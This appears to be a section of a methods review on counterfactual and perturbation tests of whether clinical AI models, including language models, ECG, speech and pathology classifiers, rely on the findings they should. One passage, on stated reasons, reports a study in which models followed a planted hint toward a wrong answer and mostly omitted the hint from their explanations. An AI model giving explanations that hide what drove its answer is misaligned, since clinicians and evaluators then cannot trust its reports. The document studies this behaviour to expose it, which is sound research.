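*Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (Zeng and Zhang, 2026) uses lists of measurements instead of prose, which avoids much of the rewriting. The researchers took the records of 2,000 intensive-care patients and asked a language model, Qwen3-8B, for the probability that each patient would need invasive mechanical ventilation within 24 hours. They gave the model the patient's earlier respiratory state, the model's own earlier estimate and a set of new measurements that they had constructed.

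The new measurements were either worse or better than the earlier ones, by one of three amounts. In the worsening versions, respiratory rate and oxygen flow went up and oxygen saturation went down. The improving versions reversed all three changes.

| Strength | Respiratory rate (breaths/min) | Saturation (points) | Oxygen flow (L/min) | Mean change in risk, worsening (points) | Mean change in risk, improving (points) |
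|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle | 4 | 2 | 1 | +16.43 | −11.66 |
| Moderate | 8 | 4 | 2 | +30.86 | −18.72 |
| Strong | 14 | 7 | 4 | +45.21 | −25.55 |

Two further versions served as sham edits. The redundant version repeated the earlier measurements, and the neutral version stated that there were no new ones. Zeng and Zhang ran all eight versions for 4,545 pairs of consecutive time points with sampling off and collected 36,360 responses.

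Sign agreement was at least 97.32% for the worsening versions and between 86.84% and 91.90% for the improving ones. Stronger edits almost always produced changes at least as large as weaker ones. The neutral version changed nothing, and the redundant version moved the estimate by only 0.74 points on average, so an extra paragraph alone had little effect. These results are strong evidence that the model's output relies on the respiratory findings, but the three measurements changed together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

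The model responded more when findings were made worse than when they were improved. This is partly because a patient with a predicted risk of 30% has 70 points of room above and only 30 below. When Zeng and Zhang divided each change by the room available, the difference reversed slightly for subtle edits but remained for moderate and strong ones. The researchers also kept the edited values within physiological bounds, and an oxygen saturation of 96% can fall by 7 points but rise by only 4. Some of the strong improvements must therefore have been smaller than the deteriorations they were paired with, which could explain part of the remaining difference.

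The model's earlier estimate also affected its answer. When the researchers kept the patient's current data fixed and raised the stated earlier risk from 10% to 90%, the new estimate rose by 26.18 points, about as much as a strong improvement lowered it. A tester who let the earlier estimate vary along with the measurements could not separate the two effects. Although the model responded to the right signals, its predictions on the original records were barely better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.545 without the earlier estimate.

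### Biomarkers in cancer records

A language model may output a list of treatments instead of a probability. In *Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents*, Turk (2026) introduced the Causal Sensitivity Score to test whether such lists change when they should. The test used 224 cancer cases. A typical record was about 80,000 characters long, and each case had a set of treatments that expert oncologists had agreed on. Turk wrote 12 edits that reverse a biomarker, remove all mention of one, add an earlier treatment that failed, add or remove an operation, or change the stage of the cancer.

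Before running any model, Turk specified how each edit should change the recommendations. For example, one edit replaces "HER2-positive" with "HER2-negative". HER2 is a protein that some breast and stomach cancers carry in large amounts, and drugs such as trastuzumab target it, so the model should stop recommending those drugs after the edit. A second language model compares the recommendations before and after the edit. It gives 1 if all the HER2 drugs are gone, 0.5 if some are gone or only the explanation has changed, and 0 if the recommendations are the same. The Causal Sensitivity Score is the average over all the edits.

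Turk compared it with the Consensus Match Score, a rubric based mainly on how many of the oncologists' treatments appear in the model's list. A model can score well by recommending the usual treatments for the patient's type of cancer, whatever else the record contains.

| Model | Consensus Match Score | Causal Sensitivity Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.610 | 0.427 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.595 | 0.432 |
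| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.575 | 0.394 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.575 | 0.309 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.548 | 0.439 |
| Grok 4.20 (reasoning) | 0.480 | 0.473 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 have the same rubric score, but Sonnet fully updated its recommendations in 32.8% of the tests and GPT-5.4 in 21.3%. Turk describes the rankings by rubric score and by full updates as nearly opposite, with a rank correlation of −0.49. With only six models, a correlation at least that strong would arise by chance 36% of the time, so that claim is weak. The difference between individual models is more convincing because each was tested on almost 800 edited records.

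Only five of the edited records had a changed cancer stage, too few to support a conclusion. Among the other kinds of edit, scores were highest for adding a failed treatment (0.582 to 0.868) and lowest for adding or removing an operation (0.039 to 0.172). The low scores for surgery, which Turk calls a safety blind spot in every model, may result from flawed edits. Three medical professionals reviewed 100 of the tests, 49 of which involved surgery. In 29 of those 49, at least one reviewer judged the edited case medically incoherent. Some of these edits had added a curative operation to the record of a patient whose cancer had already spread, and a model that rightly ignored the operation would score 0. Turk reports that scores were also low in the coherent cases, but there were only 20 of these, spread over six models.

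In another version of the surgery test, the models had to look up sections of the record themselves. Scores rose for five of the six models, by 2.5 to 20.3 points out of 100. GPT-5.4 looked up much the same sections as the others, but its score stayed at 0.050. Evidently, a model can retrieve a fact, or encode it, without its output depending on that fact.

### Why a changed answer is not enough

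Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam cases, and the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. The model also changed its answer in 14.1% of cases when the researchers reworded a sentence and left the gender alone, so the first figure on its own doesn't show that gender affected about one answer in seven.

To see what went wrong, let f(s, w) be the model's output for a case that states fact s in wording w. An edit that changes the fact to s′ also changes the wording to w′. If sampling is off, the total change in output is

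f(s′, w′) − f(s, w) = [f(s′, w′) − f(s, w′)] + [f(s, w′) − f(s, w)]

The first bracket is the effect of the fact with the wording held fixed, which is the reliance the tester wants to measure. The second is the effect of the wording with the fact held fixed. The tester observes only their sum, so a changed answer could come entirely from the wording. The tester cannot measure the brackets separately, because no one can state a pulse of 120 in the words "pulse 80". In causal inference, an edit like this is a compound treatment, because it changes something else along with the variable of interest.

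The tester estimates the size of the second bracket with a paraphrase baseline, rewording the original case without changing the fact and measuring how much the output changes. This sham edit should alter about as many words as the real edit, because larger rewordings have larger effects. When Yang and colleagues asked a model whether patients could manage at home, paraphrases flipped 6% of the answers when they altered 5% of the text, and 14% when they altered 60%. For each case, the tester subtracts the change in the output under the paraphrase from the change under the real edit, then tests whether the average difference is above zero.

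Yang and colleagues applied this to MedPerturb, a dataset from an earlier study that concluded gender and writing style affect language models' triage advice. Using 100 cases, they tested 24 combinations of two models, three yes-or-no questions and four kinds of edit. The edits swapped the patient's gender, removed it, added uncertain language or added colourful language. The researchers first ran each prompt ten times to measure the variation from sampling alone, and 14 of the 24 effects exceeded it. But 12 of those 14 did not exceed the paraphrase baseline. Repeated runs can't replace that baseline because they leave the wording unchanged.

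A baseline this strict might hide real effects, so the researchers also tried an edit that should have an obvious effect. They swapped the patient's gender and asked the models whether the patient was male. The answer flipped in 87% of cases for one model and 96% for the other, far above the baseline. With 100 cases, the test could still miss a weaker effect, and a careless paraphrase may change the clinical meaning, which makes the baseline too strict. A null result therefore means only that the tester could not distinguish the effect of the edit from that of rewording. None of the four edits was meant to change a clinical finding, so the figure of 12 out of 14 doesn't predict how often a test of lactate or heart rate would fail.

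An edit to a written case can change more than the detail being tested. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) added a sentence giving the patient's race and sex to 150 exam questions, and six models changed their answers in 20.3% of 5,400 comparisons. Unless the question already opened with an age, the added sentence also described the patient as 45 years old, even if the patient was a newborn. Some of the changed answers may therefore have nothing to do with race or sex.

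The direction of the changes is also evidence. Suppose a tester lowers the lactate from 4.2 to 1.1 in 100 cases and 15 answers change. If 14 switch from "admit" to "send home", the lactate probably mattered. If eight switch one way and seven the other, rewording alone could explain the changes, although the flip rate is 15% in both cases. The tester still needs the baseline, because calmer wording could also push answers towards "send home". But direction can reveal small effects. In a test on short biographies, Yang and colleagues found that changing a man to a woman lowered a model's log-odds of "professor" against "nurse" by about 0.5, but flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than a paraphrase did.

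### Stated reasons and actual reliance

A tester can also ask a language model to explain its answer. The explanation is another output, so it can mention a finding that did not affect the answer. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) recommends testing explanations with a separate experiment, because a model can give a complete and correct response even when its stated reasoning did not cause its answer.

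Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, ran such an experiment on ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5, using 100 medical exam questions. Each model gave an answer and up to five reasons, each with an exact quotation from the case. The researchers then blanked out one quotation at a time and ran the model again. Removing a quotation changed the answer only about 10% of the time.

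They also tested for the opposite failure, in which an input affects the answer but is missing from the explanation. When they added a hint that named a wrong option, the models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases, although they had answered at least 86% of the questions correctly without hints. The hint almost never appeared in ChatGPT's and Gemini's explanations, and it appeared in about half of Claude's. Rewording can't plausibly explain such a large shift towards one particular option. The experiment shows that an input can determine a medical answer without appearing in the explanation, although the input tested was a hint and not a clinical finding.

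The figure of 10% is harder to interpret because findings can overlap. If low blood pressure, high lactate and fever all support a diagnosis of septic shock, the model may give the same answer when any one of them is removed, just as lowering only one of two equal rates leaves 2 · max(H, R) unchanged. Afolabi and colleagues therefore treat their figure as a lower bound. To measure how much this can matter, Liao and colleagues showed five language models every combination of eight findings per case. Tests of single findings captured 18.0% of the total strength of the effects they found in groups of up to three findings, and adding tests of pairs raised this to 45.6%.

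Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, removed the clinical concepts that six models had cited in their answers to 150 exam questions. The answer changed for 23.3% of the concepts, which they count as causal. They also measured how often paraphrasing the question changed the answer. They treat this as a separate measure of robustness, but it can serve as a rough baseline for the effect of removing a concept.

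| Model | Answer changed after removing a cited concept | Answer changed after a paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 33% | 14% |
| GPT-4o mini | 25% | 16% |
| MedGemma | 23% | 10% |
| GLM-4.7 | 28% | 30% |
| MiniMax | 13% | 14% |
| OpenBioLLM | 28% | 51% |

For the last three models, removing a cited concept changed the answer no more often than a paraphrase did. The comparison is imperfect because the paraphrases reworded the whole question, while the removals affected only part of it. Still, Bolla and colleagues may count some concepts as causal only because the model changes its answer easily. In their worked example, GPT-4o mini's answer about a newborn changed when they removed the baby's heart defect from the case, but it also changed after one of three paraphrases that kept the defect.

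Unstable answers may also explain why removing a cited concept changed incorrect answers more often than correct ones (39.8% against 21.2%). Bolla and colleagues suggest instead that models reach many correct answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards. But a model's wrong answers often change on another run even when nothing is removed. In the same data, the less consistent a model's answers were across repeated runs, the more often removing a concept changed them.

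### Who decides how the answer should change

To show reliance, the output only has to change. Judging whether it changed correctly requires a reference, and some references are much stronger than others. In a few cases the reference is a formula. Deb Purkayastha and colleagues describe a question about the first dose of heparin, a drug that prevents clotting, for a patient who weighs 50 kg. The dose is 60 mL/kg × 50 kg × 0.5 units/mL = 1,500 units. If the patient weighs 100 kg instead, the correct answer is 3,000 units, which no clinician would dispute.

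Turk's rules for the cancer cases are less well supported, because one person wrote them and no independent clinician had checked them. Some are open to dispute even when the edited case is coherent. Under Turk's rule, when an edit deletes the entry for an operation, the model should plan treatment as if the operation had not happened. An oncologist might do that, or might ask whether part of the record is missing, especially if another note still refers to the patient as "post-op".

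The right direction for a finding's effect can also depend on the diagnosis. Liao and colleagues note that evidence for pneumonia may correctly lower a model's support for asthma, so a rule that a finding should "raise the risk" has to name the disease. They asked five medical reviewers to judge 130 strong effects of findings on diagnoses. All five initially agreed on 77% of them. After resolving their disagreements, the reviewers accepted 111 as valid, called 8 questionable and rejected 11. All 11 rejected effects involved absent findings, such as "no recent travel" increasing a model's support for Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder.

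Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, compared models with physicians instead of writing rules. They collected 7,356 judgements from ten physicians on original cases and on versions with the gender or tone altered. No physician saw two versions of the same case. In cases where the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same, the physicians' average accuracy rose by 0.8 points, while the five models' average accuracy fell by 1.3 to 14.2 points. This comparison favours the physicians because it includes only cases where their majority recommendation did not change.

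These results and those of Yang and colleagues can both be right. Language models may be more sensitive than physicians to the wording of a case, even if swapping the gender has no more effect than any other rewording. Sensitivity to wording is itself a problem for people who type their symptoms into a health chatbot.

Clinicians will disagree about some edits however carefully the tester writes them. A fall in oxygen saturation from 94% to 90% is worrying in a young patient with pneumonia, but 90% is within the target range for some patients with chronic lung disease. If the case doesn't make clear which kind of patient this is, a tester who accepts only one direction of change as correct will mark some competent clinicians wrong. The tester can instead show the original and edited versions to separate groups of clinicians, include asking for more information as an option, and compare the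 shift in their answers with the shift in the model's. If the clinicians split 60 to 40 on the edited case, the tester can't conclude from the model's answer that it misused the finding. A change larger than the paraphrase baseline is still evidence that the model relied on the finding.

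## Editing waveforms, recordings and images

The beats in an ECG are 0.8 seconds apart at a heart rate of 75 and 0.5 seconds apart at 120. To raise the rate from 75 to 120, a tester has to move every beat while changing as little else as possible.

The simplest edit is a time-warp, which speeds up or slows down the whole trace. Playing the trace 1.6 times as fast turns 75 beats per minute into 120, but it also makes each beat narrower. A main spike 90 milliseconds wide shrinks to 56, although the width of a real spike hardly depends on heart rate. A QT interval of 380 milliseconds shrinks to about 240, whereas Bazett's formula, which cardiologists use to adjust the interval for heart rate, predicts about 300. If a model's output changes, the model may have responded to the narrower beats rather than to their spacing.

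The tester could instead keep the beats intact and shorten only the pauses between them, but at high heart rates the intact beats no longer fit. With a QT interval of 380 milliseconds and another 160 milliseconds from the start of the beat to the spike, each beat takes 540 milliseconds, but at 120 beats per minute only 500 milliseconds are available. Both edits change more than the heart rate, so the tester needs controls that measure the effects of the other changes.

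### Changing the heart rate by time-warping

Syed ran the most thorough test of this kind, on the model that recognises states such as low blood pressure in 30-second windows. The model has seven outputs, one per state, and each has access to every channel. One output detects a heart rate above 100 in the ECG, another detects a rate below 60 in the ECG, and a third detects a rate above 100 in the pulse wave, which an optical sensor records through the skin. Because these three states are defined by heart rate, the correct output for any edited trace is known, which would not be the case for a sepsis model.

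Syed trained six versions of the model, three on labels that a simple rule computed from the waveform and three on the rate from the bedside monitor. For the test, Syed used 960 ECG windows from 43 patients. Every window had a normal heart rate (65 to 95 beats per minute), and the rule and the monitor agreed on that rate to within 5 beats per minute. Without this check, an error in the starting rate would have made every target rate wrong by the same factor. Syed then sped up or slowed down each window to produce 16 rates between 40 and 150, adding signal from the following windows when the trace had to run faster.

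A version passed for a given state if it met four criteria, each with a margin for sampling error:

1. The probability of the state rises or falls with the target rate, whichever is expected.
2. The decisions match the target rates, with a balanced accuracy above 0.70. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on positive and negative cases, so guessing gives 0.50.
3. A sham edit, which runs the warping procedure at the original speed, changes the probability by less than 0.05 on average and flips fewer than 5% of decisions.
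4. Multiplying the height of the trace by 0.6 or 1.6, which leaves the heart rate alone, flips fewer than 10% of decisions.

The next table lists the controls. Its accuracies are balanced accuracies for the output that detects a fast heart rate in the ECG.

| Control | False conclusion it prevents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Warp the ECG, pulse wave and arterial pressure together | The model hardly uses heart rate, when in fact it got the old rate from a channel the tester left alone | 0.91, against 0.71 when only the ECG was warped |
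| Sham edit | The model responds to heart rate, when it responds to traces of the resampling | One failure, in the slow-rate output of one version |
| Change of height | The model responds to heart rate, when any visible change would do | The slow-rate output failed in all three rule-trained versions |
| Random weights in the final layer only | The trained output uses heart rate, when any combination of these internal states would follow it | 0.36 |
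| Random weights throughout | Training taught the model to use heart rate, when the architecture alone produces the response | 0.52 |
| Run the simple rule on the edited trace | The model ignores heart rate, when the edit failed to change it | 0.96 |

Syed also adjusted the thresholds of the randomised models so that they fired as often as the trained ones, since otherwise they might have failed just by never firing. The models with all weights randomised failed for every state. Those with only the final layer randomised passed for at most one state, which was always a blood-pressure state. The second result is more informative because these models have the same trained internal states as the originals. Those internal states may well encode heart rate, but an output passes the test only if its own weights use it.

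Of the three versions trained on the monitor's rate, two passed for all seven states and one passed for six. Of the three rule-trained versions, two passed for five states and one passed for six. In two of the rule-trained versions, the slow-rate output met the first three criteria and failed only when the trace was made taller or shorter. Without that control, it would have appeared to respond to heart rate alone.

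The results also help rule out that the network detected a fast heart from narrower beats rather than from their closer spacing. A patient whose rate goes from 65 to 95 beats per minute should get a negative answer for a fast heart even though the beats are now 1.46 times narrower, while one whose rate goes from 95 to 105 should get a positive answer with beats only 1.11 times narrower. A network that relied on narrowness would get such pairs backwards. The monitor-trained versions detected a fast rate in the ECG with a balanced accuracy of about 0.99, so they must have relied mainly on the spacing. In one rule-trained version, the average probability crossed the decision threshold at a rate of 99.96.

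The output for a fast rate in the pulse wave relied on different channels. Warping the pulse wave alone gave this output a balanced accuracy of 0.90. Hiding the pulse wave changed the output's probability by 0.375 on average, while hiding the ECG changed it by 0.045. Two outputs of one network can therefore need different edits. A tester who warped only the ECG would have underestimated one output's reliance on rate and almost entirely missed the other's.

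The sham edit is an incomplete control because it runs at the original speed, without the filter that faster playback requires or the extra signal from later windows. All the edited windows were also clean and normal before editing. Syed also tested the reverse edit, slowing the ECG to 80 beats per minute in windows that one version had flagged as fast. The share still flagged was only 36 percentage points lower than after a sham edit. The other channels still carried the fast rate, which probably explains part of why the drop was so small. For the pulse-wave output, the drop was 88 points.

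A model can pass the test and still be inaccurate. The simple rule passed for all seven states, as expected, because it measures the edited quantities directly. But on real recordings, its estimate from the pulse wave ranked windows with an AUROC of only 0.533, barely better than chance.

A deletion is a test of reliance only if the tester runs the model again. To save computing time, a tester could instead take the stored probabilities for each window, drop the windows the model flagged, and calculate how far the patient's overall score falls. But the flagged windows are by definition the ones with high probabilities, so removing them lowers the score whatever the model relies on. When Syed did this for a fast heart rate in the ECG, using the ranks of the probabilities, the score fell by 0.253 for the trained model and 0.248 for the one with a random final layer.

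### Adding noise to speech

*Beyond Decodability: Do Acoustic Factors Drive Predictions in Speech-Based Alzheimer's Assessment?* (Kopar, Koudounas and colleagues, 2026) tests whether background noise and reverberation affect the predictions of a network trained to detect Alzheimer's disease from speech. The researchers used recordings of people describing a drawing of a kitchen scene, with 166 for training (87 from people with Alzheimer's) and 71 for a final test. They ran the recordings through HuBERT, a network pretrained on speech, and fitted a linear classifier to the internal state at each layer. The best classifier, at layer 12, had a balanced accuracy of 0.87.

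In the training recordings, reverberation differed significantly between people with and without Alzheimer's (p < .001), but the ratio of speech to noise did not (p = .489). In the final test set, reverberation did not differ significantly either (p = .216). An auditor going by these figures would worry about reverberation but not noise.

The researchers then degraded the recordings and ran the frozen classifiers again. They added either real background sounds or random hiss, at four strengths. The hiss ranged from 20 decibels below the speech to as loud as the speech. To add reverberation, they used the acoustics of real and simulated rooms, also at four strengths. They marked the speech and the gaps in each recording beforehand and kept those boundaries fixed, because noise could otherwise have changed which parts the software treated as speech.

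Noise flipped far more predictions than reverberation did. The difference was largest at layer 1 for full recordings with synthetic edits, where noise flipped 51% of predictions and reverberation flipped 8%. Flip rates mostly rose with the strength of the edit. The main exception was in the gaps between speech, where the weakest noise flipped about as many predictions as the strongest. The pattern also appeared in two other pretrained networks and in the held-out recordings.

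These results show that the classifiers rely on the noise level. They also refute the idea that a factor is harmless if it has the same average in both groups. But the 51% flip rate is hard to interpret. If the classifier originally calls about half the recordings Alzheimer's, which is roughly the true share, then about half the predictions would flip whether noise pushed every recording to the same answer or turned every answer into a coin toss. The 51% also comes from the layer 1 classifier, which is less accurate than the one at layer 12.

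Kopar and colleagues next edited the network's internal states instead of the sound, a method called steering. They averaged the difference between the noisy and clean states, then added a typical amount of that difference to the states of clean recordings. At layer 9, using the difference produced by the strongest noise, this flipped 42% of predictions. Subtracting the difference reversed the effect on the log-odds, with a correlation of −0.98. Any direction along which the network responds roughly linearly should produce the same reversal, so this result doesn't show that the direction represents noise.

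In recordings with speech, steering mostly changed "Alzheimer's" predictions to "healthy", but adding more noise to the sound shifted the layer-12 classifier towards "Alzheimer's". The steered states therefore don't reproduce everything that noise does to the network.

As a control, the researchers compared each edit with 100 random directions of the same size. They measured how closely the change in internal state aligned with the direction that separates "Alzheimer's" from "healthy" in the layer-12 classifier. For the sound edits, 44 of 48 conditions fell outside the range that covered 95% of the random directions, so not every disturbance of that size would have pointed the same way. This test is easy to pass, though, because in a space of about a thousand dimensions two random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular. The researchers applied the control only to alignment and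 did not report how many predictions the random directions flipped. For a linear classifier, alignment and the size of the change together determine the shift in log-odds, so alignment is not independent evidence, as Kopar and colleagues acknowledge.

### Is noise a cue, or does it damage other cues?

If predictions flip when a tester adds noise, the classifier may have learned that noisy recordings come from one group. Or the noise may have covered up something else that the classifier uses. Take two classifiers, where P is the share of long pauses the network can detect, N is the noise level, and both run from 0 to 1:

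- Classifier A has log-odds of 4P − 2.
- Classifier B has log-odds of 2 − 4N.

For a quiet recording with clear pauses, the pause measure P is 1, the noise measure N is 0, and classifiers A and B both return 2. Adding loud noise raises N to 1 and fills the pauses, which lowers P to 0. Both classifiers then return −2, although only B uses noise as a cue. The tester could tell them apart by shortening the pauses without adding noise, which would lower A's output and leave B's unchanged.

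The group comparison makes B less likely in the Alzheimer's study, since a classifier is unlikely to learn a cue that doesn't separate the groups. It doesn't rule B out, because one noise measurement can't capture every difference between backgrounds. With 166 recordings and a very large number of features, a classifier's output may also depend on noise by chance, even if noise doesn't help it classify the recordings.

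The inputs may also have been unrealistic. The original recordings had an average speech-to-noise ratio of about 77 on the researchers' measure, with a standard deviation of about 33. If that scale is comparable to the one they used for adding noise, even the weakest hiss, at 20 decibels, made a recording much noisier than most of the training data.

Adding reverberation flipped fewer predictions, but there is better evidence that the classifier had learned reverberation as a cue. By the researchers' measure, the Alzheimer's group's recordings had less reverberation in the training data. A classifier that had learned this difference should move towards "healthy" when reverberation is added. In recordings with speech, most of the flips did go from "Alzheimer's" to "healthy". Damage to the speech could push predictions the same way, so this evidence is only suggestive.

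A classifier given only the gaps between speech could still detect Alzheimer's better than chance, and added noise strongly affected it. Damaged speech is an unlikely explanation for that effect, because the gaps contain almost no speech. But the noise would also cover other possible cues in the gaps, such as the hum of a particular room.

Background cues are a serious concern. In *All I Hear is Noise?*, Jouaiti and Ma (2026) cite a result of nearly 100% accuracy for detecting Alzheimer's from the silent parts of the Pitt corpus. This corpus is part of DementiaBank, which is also the source of the recordings in the Alzheimer's study. Jouaiti and Ma trained classifiers on five other datasets, using either full recordings or only the parts without speech. They measured performance with the F1-score, which runs from 0 to 1 and balances missed cases against false alarms. For dysarthria, a disorder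 of the muscles used in speaking, the non-speech parts scored 0.90 and the full recordings 0.87 with features from one pretrained network. For Parkinson's disease in one dataset, the non-speech parts scored only 0.46, against 0.74 for full recordings.

These classifiers show what information the background contains, but not that a classifier trained on full recordings would use it, since Jouaiti and Ma trained a new classifier for each condition. The samples are also small. The dysarthria dataset has 15 speakers, of whom about three were in the test set.

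Removing noise with software doesn't establish whether a model relies on noise either, because, like adding noise, it changes several things at once. With the same features, noise removal lowered the score on the non-speech parts from 0.90 to 0.71 for dysarthria, as one would expect if noise were the cue. But with another set of features, it raised the score for Parkinson's disease from 0.52 to 0.87.

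Three more experiments could help show whether the classifier uses background noise as a cue or the noise simply damages the speech. A tester could swap the backgrounds of patients and healthy speakers at the same loudness, which should shift the predictions only if the background is a cue. Muffling the speech without adding noise would measure the effect of damage alone. The tester could also train a new classifier on the noisy recordings. If it did as well as the original did on clean ones, the noisy recordings must still contain the information about the disease, and the original classifier must have failed to use it correctly.

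### Generated counterfactuals

Some changes are too complicated to make by hand. In atrial fibrillation, for example, heartbeats come at uneven intervals and their shape changes. A tester can instead train a generative network on real recordings and use it to produce a version of a patient's recording with a different rhythm. Researchers call this version a counterfactual.

Pham, Ma and colleagues (2026) do this for pulse waves in *PulseFlow*. Their method has three steps:

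1. A network compresses the 30-second recording, x, into 128 numbers, z. A second, reversible network then turns z into u, which is meant to contain what is particular to this recording apart from its rhythm.
2. The researchers change the rhythm label from normal to fibrillation and keep u, along with the patient's age, sex and body-mass index.
3. The second network runs backwards from u under the new label to give z′, and a decoder turns z′ into a waveform. The method then adds back any detail of the original that the compression had lost.

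A separate classifier classified 93.1% of the generated recordings as fibrillation, compared with 92.6% of real fibrillation recordings. Pham and colleagues also tested whether the generated recordings still resembled the patient. Another network identified the right patient out of 20 from 17.2% of the generated recordings, compared with 5% expected by chance. With real recordings of the same patient in both rhythms, it was right in 19.7% of cases. The method therefore preserves about as many of the patient's characteristics as this check can detect, but the check's low accuracy on real recordings means it would miss many of them.

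Realistic output doesn't determine which counterfactual is right. Suppose each recording has a state z, spread evenly between −1 and 1 in both normal and fibrillation recordings. A generator that converts normal recordings to fibrillation could keep z or reverse its sign. Both choices produce a perfectly realistic set of fibrillation recordings, but the two choices give nearly every patient different recordings. Pham and colleagues use 400 patients recorded in both rhythms to guide the choice, but still describe the result as implied by their model, not as a uniquely identified biological outcome.

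*PulseFlow* generates recordings for training classifiers, not for testing which signals they rely on. When a classifier had only one real fibrillation patient to learn from, adding generated recordings raised its AUROC from 67.6% to 83.6%. Slightly wrong counterfactuals can still be useful for training, but in a test of reliance, any unintended difference between the original recording and its counterfactual could be the reason the output changed.

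*ExECG* (Jang and Jo, 2026), a software package for explaining ECG models, includes an example in which a generator altered an ECG until a classifier's probability of fibrillation rose from 0.0005 to 0.7712. The new trace had two signs of fibrillation, a weaker P-wave (the small bump before each main spike) and irregular spacing of the beats. But it also had irregular wave shapes and more variable peaks, which Jang and Jo say are not directly attributable to fibrillation. Any of these changes could have raised the probability.

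Syed chose the edit and measured the output, whereas here the user chooses the output and the generator finds an edit that produces it. The evidence is therefore what the generator changed, not the rise in probability. To find out which change mattered, a tester could make each one separately on the original trace, first weakening the P-waves, then making the spacing irregular, then varying the peaks.

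An image generated to show a change in disease can also look as if it came from a different patient. In *When the Edit Changes the Patient*, Posada, Karbole and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens with cross-sectional retinal scans from people with age-related macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision. Three methods edited each scan to match the written report of another real scan of the same patient. The two scans showed different stages of the disease in only 26% of cases, so most requested changes were smaller ones within a stage. The images were of high quality, and all three methods made the requested changes about equally well.

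The researchers then asked four clinically trained readers whether pairs of scans showed the same eye. Each reader judged 240 pairs, including 60 pairs of real scans as a control. For two of the methods, the readers did about as well as on real pairs. For the third, SDEdit, they more often judged the original and edited scans to be from different eyes. SDEdit adds noise to the original scan and then removes the noise guided by the new description, so the network must generate whatever the noise erased. With every method, stronger edits lost more of the eye's identity.

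Posada and colleagues first chose SDEdit's settings for realism and successful editing, the usual criteria. When they also considered identity, they could choose gentler settings that preserved much more of it with little loss of realism or editing success. They measured identity with one network that recognises whether two scans show the same eye and another that predicts sex. Anyone testing reliance needs similar checks, because if an edit meant to add disease also changes the patient's apparent sex, a changed prediction might be due to either.

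A generated counterfactual also needs a sham edit, in which the generator reproduces the image without changing the attribute. *AI alignment in medical imaging* (Ma, Quinzan and colleagues, 2026) includes one in its test of whether chest X-ray models rely on a patient's race. A generator produced a version of each X-ray for each of three racial groups, and a statistical test compared the model's predictions. When the generator kept the patient's own group, a network trained to tell generated from real images did hardly better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.52. This makes it unlikely that the tested models respond to traces left by the generator. The AUROC was somewhat higher when the group changed. Ma and colleagues attribute this to leftover features of the original group, but generator traces that appear only when the group changes would also raise the AUROC.

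In an evaluation of 1,000 classifiers on artificial data, for which the correct answer could be calculated, the test detected 96.1% of the classifiers that relied on the attribute. It also raised a false alarm for 22.0% of the rest, although its nominal false-alarm rate was 5%. Some of these alarms may be justified, because a classifier counted as not relying on the attribute if its expected prediction stayed the same in at least 80% of cases. At these rates, about 81% of alarms would be correct if half of all models relied on the attribute, but only about a third would be if one model in ten did.

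On real X-rays, the false-alarm rate was about 15%. The right answers for these X-rays are unknown, so Ma and colleagues estimated them with their own generator. An error in the generator could therefore affect both the test and the answers they scored it against.

### Transplanting real tissue

A tester can avoid using a generator by moving a piece of one real image into another, as Hernandez, Herrera and colleagues (2026) did in *Where slide-level foundation-model classifiers fail on atypical breast lesions*. Their models classify microscope slides of breast tissue as benign, atypical or malignant. Slides are very large, so the software cuts each one into small tiles, and a pretrained network converts each tile into a list of numbers. A classifier then weighs all the tiles and gives one result for the slide. Experts had outlined the abnormal regions in 387 slides.

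For a transplant, the researchers took the numbers for the tiles in an outlined region of one patient's slide and added them to the tiles from another patient's benign slide. They did not edit pixels, so there was no visible seam. Both slides came from the test set, which prevents the model from recognising tissue from its training data. They repeated the experiment with four pretrained networks.

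The first transplants used atypical ductal hyperplasia, an overgrowth of abnormal cells that is not yet cancer. Hernandez and colleagues inserted between one and eight regions to produce a dose-response curve. Eight regions raised the probability of "malignant" by 0.20 and of "atypical" by only 0.06. The models clearly responded to the atypical tissue, but mostly by treating it as cancer. The gap between the two classes widened as the dose rose, a pattern that distinguishes this response from the small general disturbance a single dose might have suggested. The researchers also inserted normal tissue from other patients, because adding any tiles changes the composition of a slide.

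The effect of atypical tissue depended on the slide it came from. One atypical region from a slide with invasive cancer raised the probability of "malignant" by 0.030 to 0.071, depending on the network. A region from a slide whose worst lesion was atypical raised it by 0.005 to 0.009, although experts had labeled both kinds of region atypical. A tester who used only one kind of donor slide could therefore have reached quite different conclusions about how the models respond to atypical tissue, depending on which kind it was.

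Hernandez and colleagues tested whether the models had learned the error from their training labels. Each slide is labeled with its most severe lesion, so atypical tissue next to a cancer counts as malignant during training. The researchers removed the 75 malignant slides with outlined atypical tissue and retrained the models. As a control, they removed 75 other malignant slides, because a smaller training set might have changed the response by itself. The effect of the transplants did not weaken, so the labels don't explain it. The researchers conclude that it comes from the way the pretrained networks represent these regions.

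The effect also depends on the background slide. The same region of flat epithelial atypia, a small and subtle lesion, had less effect in a benign slide with more tissue, so a test that used only slides with a lot of tissue could have missed it.

Finally, the researchers reversed the experiment by deleting the lesion that gave a slide its label. They compared the result with deleting the same number of random tiles, to separate the effect of removing the lesion from the effect of making the slide smaller. Deleting the lesion lowered the output for the slide's own class when the lesion was an early cancer confined to the milk ducts, but not when it was atypical. The models may still rely on atypical lesions, because the experts outlined only representative regions and the models could have used similar tissue that remained elsewhere in the slide. The insertions are better evidence for atypical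 lesions because they start from slides with a benign label.

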